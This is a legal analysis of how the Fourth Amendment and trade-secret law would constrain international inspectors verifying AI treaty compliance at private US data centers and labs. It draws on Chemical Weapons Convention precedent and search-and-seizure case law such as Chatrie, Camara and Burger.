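# Fourth Amendment and Trade-Secret Limits on International Inspection of Private AI Facilities

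## What international inspectors would need from a private AI facility

International inspection of AI facilities is a proposed way to check whether countries keep their promises about artificial intelligence. Inspectors from an international body or another country would visit the data centers where companies train and run AI models and the laboratories where they design them. In the United States, most of these sites belong to private companies. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a company keeps secret, would both restrict inspectors' access.

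The closest working precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. Under the treaty, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants, including American ones. An AI agreement would raise the same two legal questions of when inspectors may enter and what they may learn and take away. The second question is harder for AI because inspectors would mostly want records of computation rather than chemical samples, and those records are often what the company is trying to protect.

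### What an agreement might limit

Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Because training takes so much hardware, many proposals limit the number of chips or the FLOP, which is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

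*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility, meaning one its government has reported to the inspecting body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The 16-chip threshold would cover many universities and small companies as well as the large developers.

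Other proposals would reach fewer facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Its example requirements include regular tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards on widely used models, restrictions on military models and disclosure of how much computation went into training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical US-China deal with no cap, in which each side would declare its large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them.

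How much access an inspector needs inside a company depends largely on the rule. An inspector can check a limit on chips by counting them, but to check a limit on how people use a model, they have to examine the model and its users' requests.

### What inspectors would ask to see

Inspectors would first need to count a facility's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology approach that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit a data center, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have each government file a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations, quantities, available serial numbers and the connections between chips, and update it at least every 90 days. To check a register against a building, inspectors would need the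 floor plan and access to the server halls.

A correct count of the chips does not show what they have been used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that inspectors read the chips' activity logs, examine records of large training runs and look for tampered hardware. Power records can give a rough estimate of total computation, though Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart think that if a government were trying to cheat, inspectors would struggle to tell one kind of work from another using power readings and similar outside measurements, and that temporary access to the source code would improve their chances.

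Some checks would require even more access. Inspectors might ask for part of a declared workload to be rerun to see whether it gives the declared result, which requires the code, the data and often the weights. Tests of a model's abilities mean little unless inspectors know that the tested model is the one in use, and confirming that also requires the weights. Some technical methods might make both checks possible without showing inspectors the code, data or weights. Wasil and colleagues also propose code reviews and interviews with key staff at the developer's offices. Scher and colleagues would add auditors from the United States and China, stationed inside selected high-risk organizations.

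| What inspectors would want | What it would help them check | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Whether the site matches its declaration | The company's total computing capacity |
| Building layout and cabling | Whether there are undeclared chips or connections | Cluster design and weak points in security |
| Power and network records | How hard the chips worked, and when | The timing and scale of product development |
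| Workload logs | Whether the jobs fit the rules | Research plans and customers' activity |
| Code and training records | Whether the developer used permitted methods | Techniques that competitors lack |
| Model weights | Whether the tested model is the one in use | The whole model, if anyone copies it |
| Staff interviews | Whether the company's account holds together | Unpublished research |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, six include short-notice "challenge" inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. It assesses only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. A survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. The survey's strictest grade of audit, which combines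 short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring, is not yet feasible.

### Whose property is in the building

One data center can hold the property of several parties. Suppose that a real-estate company owns the building and supplies its power and cooling. A cloud provider leases the halls and owns the chips. An AI developer rents the chips and keeps its code and model weights on them. The developer's customers, perhaps a hospital and a law firm, send in documents for the model to process. (Sometimes a single large company fills the first three roles.)

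The building's owner, the cloud provider and the AI developer each have a separate legal interest. The owner can let inspectors into the building but has no right to hand over the cloud provider's logs. The cloud provider can show inspectors its chips, but the model weights on them belong to the developer, which may have promised its customers confidentiality. Because Fourth Amendment rights are personal, a party can generally object only to a search of its own premises, papers or effects. One visit could therefore produce several objections on different grounds, and one party's consent would not necessarily bind the others.

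Treaty proposals only partly address this. In Daley's example, national law would bind laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centers in private hands, but might move smaller groups of chips into bigger shared facilities, where the owners would use them remotely. That would make inspection easier and put more owners' chips in the same building.

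### Routine and challenge inspections

The CWC has two main kinds of industry inspection, and AI proposals borrow both. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly assigned visit to a declared facility to check that its declaration is accurate. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at the request of a member state that suspects another of a violation.

Many AI proposals add a permanent presence. Scher and colleagues want continuous verification at declared sites, with in-person inspectors as one option, and they point to American parallels. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspection staff on site. These are useful precedents for constant supervision of a private business, but weaker ones for foreign inspection, because the people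 on site are US officials enforcing US law.

Challenge inspections exist because declarations can be false or incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which used public sources and looked only for large sites, had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A challenge inspection might well target an ordinary-looking building whose owner has never dealt with an inspector.

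The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so the United States could block an inspection on its own soil. After approval, the host country would have 24 hours to provide access, and officials from a member country could meanwhile inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A US court would have about a day to hear any objection, and the searches would cover people and vehicles as well as buildings.

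Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The talks on a comprehensive ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which most needed on-site inspection. Inspections provided assurance but also opportunities for spying, and Daley expects the same conflict over AI. The usual compromise is managed access, rules that let the inspected side shield sensitive items while showing inspectors enough to judge compliance.

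### The Fourth Amendment, treaties and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". It also provides that "no Warrants shall issue, but upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and it requires warrants to describe the place to be searched and the persons or things to be seized. Courts apply these protections to business premises as well as homes. The amendment restrains only the government, but the government would probably be closely involved in an AI inspection, since a US statute would compel the company to admit the inspectors and US officials would escort them.

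A treaty cannot override the constitutional limits on these inspections. The principle comes from *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a Supreme Court case about two American women accused of killing their husbands, both servicemen, on military posts in England and Japan. Military courts had tried the women without a jury, under a federal statute and agreements with the host countries. The Court held that the military could not try these civilians for capital crimes in peacetime. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress, or any other branch of government, from the restraints of the Constitution. Only three other justices joined his opinion, and two more agreed with the result on narrower grounds, but the Court described the principle as well established in *Boos v. Barry* (1988).

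The Senate could approve a treaty that promises foreign inspectors entry to any data center in the country. The treaty would bind the United States internationally, but under *Reid* it could not authorize an unreasonable search. If a judge stopped an inspection as unconstitutional, the government might breach the treaty by complying with the ruling. Most of the legal difficulty is in deciding which inspections are unreasonable, a question *Reid* does not settle.

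Trade-secret law bears mainly on what inspectors may learn. Under the federal definition, business, scientific or technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The weights of an unreleased model easily fit this definition, but weights that anyone can download and the size of a building that a satellite can photograph do not. Confidential business information is a wider category that includes trade secrets and other commercial or financial information that a company keeps private and the law protects.

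Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but it must also give the US and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered, including inspection results. An American developer might object to that clause even if it trusted the inspectors completely.

### The position in December 2026

At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also began a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Mills (2026) noted in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit ended without a binding AI agreement.

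Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Ng wrote that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI at the gathering (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His opposition makes an early agreement on inspectors look unlikely.

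In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, some of whose workplaces inspectors would visit, included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement does not mention inspection or verification, but rival countries are unlikely to slow down together without a way to check on each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

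No treaty in force gives international inspectors a right to check the AI work of a private company in the United States, and no US court appears to have ruled on such an inspection. The available guidance comes from cases about domestic searches and from the arrangements Congress made for chemical and nuclear inspectors.

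## Which verification methods count as a search

The Fourth Amendment limits only searches and seizures. If a verification method is neither, the amendment does not require the government to have a warrant or any suspicion before using it. A court reviewing a method would therefore first ask whether it is a search.

### The two tests

Courts use two tests for a search, and a verification method that meets either one counts as a search. Under the older test, the government conducts a search when it physically intrudes on private property to obtain information. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored its movements for 28 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled that attaching the device was a search because the police had physically occupied private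 property to gather information.

The newer test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls from a public telephone booth without entering it. Under *Katz*, the government also conducts a search when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Courts have no formula for deciding which expectations qualify. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject, the majority relied on historical "guideposts", such as the aim of preventing overly pervasive police surveillance.

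Both tests protect businesses. The main case on business premises is *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). During a citywide round of inspections, a Seattle fire inspector tried to enter a locked commercial warehouse without a warrant or any reason to suspect a violation. The owner refused to let him in and was convicted for it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that officials may enter private commercial premises without consent only under a suitable warrant procedure.

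Businesses still have less protection than homes. The *See* ruling covers only the parts of a business that are closed to the public, which at a data center means almost everything beyond the reception desk. The justices also accepted that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes.

### Why an international inspector counts as the government

The Fourth Amendment does not restrain foreign governments, but it can apply to inspections by an international body if those inspections count as acts of the United States. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Department's nuclear agency, concluded that inspections under the draft Chemical Weapons Convention would count as such acts, partly because the inspectors would get their authority from a federal statute, and Congress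 cannot give foreign officials powers that U.S. officials lack.

The second reason is that the US government controls its own territory and would take part in an inspection from issuing visas to reviewing the final report. It would also have to compel any owner who refused to cooperate. Stockton found no American decision suggesting that the Constitution would not apply when foreign officials search Americans inside the country.

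The lawyer Burrus Carnahan argued the opposite in 1991, saying that the amendment does not apply to inspections by an international organization, just as it does not apply to searches by private individuals. But the amendment does apply to a private search when the private party acts as the government's instrument or agent, and an inspector looks much like an agent if federal law requires the owner to admit them. Most commentators sided with Stockton. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, found nearly universal agreement that a CWC challenge inspection in the United States would be a search.

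The agency rule could also affect whistleblower programs, which Baker and colleagues include among their main verification methods. An engineer who takes workload logs to inspectors on her own initiative is a private party, but if officials ask her to fetch particular files, she may become their agent, and her copying may become a government search.

### From satellite images to the server hall

The table shows whether each method would likely count as a search when the US government carries it out, requires it or helps with it, and the company has not consented.

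| Method | Is it a search? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Probably not | They show the outside of an industrial site |
| Thermal imaging | Unsettled | The main ruling protects homes |
| Electricity bills | Probably not | They are the utility's business records |
| Chip sellers' records | Probably not | The buyer gave the seller the information |
| Cloud provider's billing records | Probably not | The provider keeps them for its own business |
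| Workload logs held by a cloud provider | Unsettled | The provider makes them, but they reveal the customer's work |
| Code and weights on rented chips | Probably | They resemble private documents in storage |
| Sensors or cameras installed on site | Yes | Someone must physically attach them to private property |
| Reports sent by the chips | Unsettled | It depends on how much they reveal and who must send them |
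| Entry to non-public areas | Yes | It meets both tests |

**Satellite and aerial images.** In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Environmental Protection Agency did not conduct a search when it hired a commercial photographer to photograph the company's Michigan plant from an airplane. The company had refused the agency a second visit. Stockton reads the case as covering overflights of open industrial sites with fairly unsophisticated equipment.

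The Court warned that using equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant. Companies now sell detailed satellite images to the public, so the warning probably no longer covers those images, though it might still cover a spy satellite with much sharper sensors. If China photographed an American data center with its own satellite and no American help, the Fourth Amendment would not apply.

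Dow also argued that trade-secret law would have barred its competitors from taking such pictures. The Court replied that the government wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. An AI company would have a stronger argument than Dow did if the images went to a country that supports rival developers.

Inspectors can also use their own senses from any place open to the public. Stockton explains that officials do not conduct a search when they see, hear or smell what anyone nearby could detect. An inspector on a public road could count a data center's cooling units and backup generators.

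**Thermal imaging.** Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so a thermal image may show whether a building is in use and roughly how hard its cooling system is working. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents on a public street pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from marijuana grow lamps. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the device detected only heat and showed no intimate details.

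*Kyllo* offers AI companies only limited support because the Court distinguished *Dow* on the ground that an industrial complex lacks the special protection of a home. Companies still have some privacy indoors, and Hersey and Ventura cite *Dow* for the point that even a highly regulated chemical company has a reasonable expectation of privacy. An image of rooftop cooling equipment is therefore probably not a search, but using a device that reveals activity inside a closed server hall might be.

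Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Under *Jones*, attaching such a device without the owner's consent would be a search because of the physical intrusion alone, even if the device collected very little. The Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" the government obtains. A sensor that reveals less may make the search more reasonable, but installing it would probably still be a search.

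The draft CWC also allowed monitoring equipment at the edge of a site during a challenge inspection. Stockton thought such equipment might be constitutional if it picked out information relevant to the treaty and revealed nothing private.

**Reports from the chips.** A manufacturer could build a reporting function into a chip before selling it, so nobody would have to intrude on the buyer's property. The closest case is *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which agents hid a radio beeper in a can of chemicals before the buyer collected it. The Supreme Court held that handing over the can was not a search, but that monitoring the beeper inside a private home was, because it revealed something the agents could not have observed from outside. A chip that reports its workload from inside a locked hall reveals far more than a beeper, though a business facility has less Fourth Amendment protection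 than a home.

The government could instead require the company to file reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to report on its compliance with a regulator's ruling, and said that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. A monthly total of computation, sent automatically, would resemble those reports, but a continuous account of every job would be closer to surveillance, and a court might well treat it as a search.

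**Physical entry.** Inspectors who enter a server hall without consent conduct a search under both tests. If they took away a chip, they would also be seizing it. Copying files may be a seizure too. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court found that police meaningfully interfered with a man's property interest in his search history when they copied it. Entry can still be lawful, because the amendment forbids only unreasonable searches and judges can issue warrants for regulatory visits.

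### Records that someone else holds

Inspectors could learn a great deal without visiting the site, because chip sellers know who bought their products, utilities know how much power a building uses, and cloud providers know who rented which machines. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this rule to checks and deposit slips held by a bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the rule to the numbers a person dials.

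Sales records and electricity bills fit the doctrine easily. In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), a federal appeals court enforced a subpoena for customers' power records. Frequent meter readings are harder to classify. In 2018, another appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search, though a reasonable one, when it collected household electricity readings every 15 minutes, because they revealed what people were doing at home. Detailed readings from a data center could show when a training run began and ended, but they would not expose anyone's home life.

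The Supreme Court first refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a new kind of digital record in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained wireless carriers' records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search because they revealed a person's life in extraordinary detail, and because people do not truly "share" them when carrying a phone is practically necessary in modern society. The Court called its decision narrow, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some federal courts have been reluctant to extend it.

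The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the bank. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held that obtaining his location data from Google was a search under the Fourth Amendment, because people can reasonably expect records of where their cell phones have been to stay private. It was a search even though the data covered only two hours and came from a third party.

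The Court did not decide whether the search was reasonable. It sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether the warrant was specific enough and rested on probable cause at each step. Five justices joined the main opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, and three justices dissented.

### What *Chatrie* means for corporate computing records

*Chatrie* concerns the location of a person's phone, and it leaves *Miller* in force. Its reasoning does not fit most corporate records well. A list of rented chips reveals little about anyone's private life, and a company that negotiates a cloud contract makes a more deliberate choice than someone who accepts a prompt on a phone. The government could therefore still argue that obtaining a cloud provider's invoices is not a search of the developer.

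Files that a developer stores with the provider are different. The majority compared Chatrie's location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. Source code and model weights on rented chips are similar. In *Supreme Court Reinforces Privacy Protections*, the law firm Fenwick expects companies to use this reasoning in disputes over other kinds of data that providers hold. Workload logs are a likely subject of such disputes, since the provider creates them for its own purposes but they can reveal a customer's research plans.

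Gorsuch's approach might protect developers better. He would drop the privacy test and ask whether the government had searched someone's "papers" or "effects". In his view, Chatrie's location history was his property because he could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it. A developer has at least as strong a claim to weights that it created and guards. But no other justice joined his opinion.

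Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that Google had given the police a spreadsheet of facts drawn from Chatrie's files, and that nobody owns the facts about his own past movements. On that view, a cloud provider that told inspectors a customer had used 5,000 chips for three months would not be handing over anything the customer owned.

Inspectors who do not know which customer to ask about might want a cloud provider to check every account and list the jobs above a permitted size. This resembles what the Congressional Research Service calls a reverse warrant, in which police start with a fact and look for the people who match it. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court held that one such warrant was unconstitutionally general because Google had to search 592 million accounts to comply. The Colorado court in *Seymour* accepted a search of Google's whole database because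 the search terms narrowed the results so much. *Chatrie* did not settle this disagreement, which would matter to AI inspectors if courts decided that the Fourth Amendment protects workload logs.

The Stored Communications Act adds statutory protection by restricting what communications and cloud companies may disclose. The government needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on the type of data. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) warns that after *Chatrie*, a court order short of a warrant may no longer be enough for some sensitive data. Congress could amend the act to carry out an AI agreement, but it could not lower the constitutional minimum.

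### Subpoenas and review before compliance

An agency that wants business records usually sends an administrative subpoena, a written demand that requires neither a judge's prior approval nor probable cause. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), as law.co summarizes it, the Supreme Court required only that the law authorize the subpoena, that the records be relevant and that the demand not be unreasonably broad. Stockton recommended that Congress authorize administrative subpoenas in the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and an AI agreement would probably need them too.

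The recipient's main protection is the right to have a judge or another neutral official review the demand before the recipient has to comply. The Court relied on this practice in *See*, explaining that a company can challenge a subpoena in court before it suffers any penalty for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a city ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an operator who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because operators had no opportunity for review before they had to comply.

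The review in *Patel* can be quick. A hotel operator could ask an administrative law judge to cancel the subpoena, and police who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. If an AI developer objected to handing over its workload logs, US officials could likewise seal a copy on site to preserve the evidence while a judge considered the objection. The judge would have to rule quickly to meet the 24-hour deadline that Scher and colleagues propose.

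This right is of little use to a company that does not know about the demand. Security Boulevard's *How the Supreme Court's Third Party Subpoena Doctrine Empowers Governments* (2026) points out that when the government subpoenas a bank, an email provider or another third party, the person under investigation may never find out. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud provider could be in the same position. Its contract could require the provider to warn it, but a secrecy order might override that promise. Congress could solve the problem more reliably by requiring inspectors to notify the developer and give it a short time to object.

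## Routine inspections of declared data centers and labs

A routine inspection is scheduled or randomly selected, so US officials could not show probable cause to believe that the company had broken a rule. Courts have still accepted such inspections for decades. Officials usually need an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue for a regulatory inspection based on a neutral plan for selecting sites. In a few closely regulated industries, they need no warrant. An AI statute could very probably rely on administrative warrants, but it is much less clear that it could authorize inspections without them.

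### Administrative warrants

The administrative warrant comes from *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the companion case to *See*. As the Tenth Circuit recounted in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that Roland Camara was living in part of a ground floor, which the occupancy permit did not allow. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to refuse because, without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law requires an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority.

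The Court then made the warrant easy to get. A judge could find probable cause without evidence about Camara's own rooms, as long as "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" for inspecting the area covered the building. A legislature or agency writes these standards in advance to set which places officials inspect, how often and for what. The standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood.

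The Court dropped the suspicion requirement after weighing the public's need for inspections against the intrusion. Inspectors cannot see faulty wiring from the street, so they would miss most of the danger if they had to suspect a particular building first. They were also trying to get hazards fixed rather than to collect evidence of crimes, and the public had long accepted such visits. Hersey and Ventura add that the selection plan protects the occupant because it stops officials from singling people out. The reasoning applies well to AI, since a forbidden training run and a permitted one look much the same from outside the building.

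*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the rule to workplaces. A federal safety inspector entered the customer area of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business and asked to see the working areas. The agency had chosen the firm through its selection process, not in response to a complaint. The owner refused, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. But the agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral sources, such as the distribution of workers across industries and the desired frequency of inspections.

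The government had argued that warrants would destroy the element of surprise. The Court expected most owners to consent. If an owner refused, the inspector could seek a warrant *ex parte*, with the judge hearing only the government's side, and then return unannounced.

In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), the Justice Department applied these cases to the CWC's routine inspections. The OPCW would choose among declared plants by neutral, objective criteria, inspect them only to check their declarations and treaty compliance, and visit most of them no more than twice a year. Owners who had declared their plants would know that inspectors might come. The department concluded that these conditions were enough for an administrative warrant if an owner refused entry. The same argument could apply to an AI agreement with declared sites and neutral selection.

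### When inspectors need no warrant

The Supreme Court began to allow some inspections without a warrant in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). After a federal tax agent noticed a possible liquor-tax violation by a New York caterer, agents returned, broke the lock on a storeroom that the company's president refused to open, and took bottles. The Court said that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, as it had in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But it ruled against the agents because the statute allowed only a fine for refusing entry and did not authorize force. Congress would likewise have to decide whether inspectors could force their way into a data center if its operator refused them entry.

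Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell*, the Court extended the exception to gun dealers, although federal gun regulation had a much shorter history. A pawnshop operator with a federal license unlocked his gun storeroom after an agent told him that the law required no warrant, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court reasoned that inspectors had to come unannounced, and perhaps often, to catch illegal guns, whereas the building-code violations in *See* were hard to hide or fix quickly. The dealer had also accepted a license knowing that inspections came with it, and he received a copy of the rules every year.

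*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned mines, which federal law required officials to inspect regularly, in some cases at least four times a year. The Court upheld these warrantless inspections but warned that such inspections might be unconstitutional if they were "so random, infrequent, or unpredictable" that the owner had no real expectation of them.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated industry:

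1. The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection program must be certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

New York's law met the third condition partly because it gave junkyard operators notice of inspections, limited visits to business hours, and allowed police to examine only records and vehicles.

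These conditions matter only if the industry is closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest registers, the Court said it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses. The majority cited a brief from Google to support its point that if such general rules were enough, hardly any business would fall outside the exception.

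The Los Angeles ordinance would have failed even if hotels had qualified as a closely regulated industry. The city argued that operators given time to object could falsify their registers, but the Court replied that this argument could be made against any recordkeeping rule. The ordinance also let police choose which hotels to search and when.

Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads *Patel* as restricting the whole doctrine. Lower courts have been less strict. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia listed businesses that lower courts had already treated as closely regulated, including pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a massage parlor, despite the owner's argument that *Patel* had changed the law.

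The Tenth Circuit was more careful in *Johnson*, which concerned a Kansas couple who boarded and trained bird dogs on their homestead. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether their business was closely regulated. According to animallaw.info, the relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of regulation, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and the threat the business could pose. The court also rejected the couple's argument that the exception could never apply to a home. This could matter under the draft by Scher and colleagues, since a small company could keep more than 16 chips in its founder's house.

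A recent case about lobster boats indicates how much the exception might allow. Maine requires federally licensed lobster fishers to carry a GPS tracker that records the boat's position once a minute, even on personal trips. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit upheld the rule under the *Burger* conditions. It did not decide whether lobstering is closely regulated, because the plaintiffs had conceded the point in the lower court and the judges would not let them withdraw the concession. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Pacific Legal Foundation's lawyers argued that almost all businesses are now heavily regulated, so the exception could spread to many of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (Whittle, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent, and the First Circuit's ruling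 stands.

### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

No court appears to have decided whether frontier AI, the building of the most capable models, is a closely regulated industry. Legal scholars have mostly written about related questions. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines when the government would violate the Constitution by making cloud providers hand over their customers' data. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) discusses regulators' demands for data from companies such as Uber and Airbnb, which had moved into transportation and housing, markets that governments already regulated heavily. AI developers did not enter an old regulated trade in the same way, so a court would have to look mainly at the AI industry's own record.

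A government lawyer could argue that AI training qualifies for the same treatment as gun shops and junkyards, because a model can cause serious harm after it leaves the building. Like data centers, gun shops and junkyards are not dangerous workplaces in the way that mines are. The Court worried about what criminals do with guns after a sale, and it noted in *Burger* that junkyards provide the main market for stolen vehicles and parts.

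State legislatures have started to act on that concern. According to the law firm Akerman, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to write plans for severe or catastrophic risks and update them every year. Both also require companies to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because three states regulate the same companies, a court could find that similar schemes exist across jurisdictions, which is one of the factors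 in *Johnson*.

Congress might add much more regulation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers under such a law would have reason to expect inspections.

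A short history of regulation would not necessarily defeat the argument. In *Dewey*, the Court said it would be absurd if a new industry with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant merely because its regulation was recent. In *Burger*, it relied partly on the older regulation of related trades such as secondhand dealing.

One argument against treating AI development as a closely regulated industry is that its regulation is both new and thin. None of the three federal proposals is law. Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking whether a developer follows its own plan, and Illinois relies on private auditors. AI developers have mostly had to produce documents, whereas liquor dealers and mine operators were used to government inspectors.

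The industry's boundaries are also hard to define. One data center may serve a frontier developer and many unrelated customers. Hersey and Ventura object that CWC challenge inspections could reach makers of pens and detergents, whereas the law in *Dewey* covered a single industry. A statute that applied to every large group of chips would have a similar problem. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models or uses, which would define the industry more narrowly. But developers often rent their chips, and a cloud provider or landlord could argue that it belongs to a different industry.

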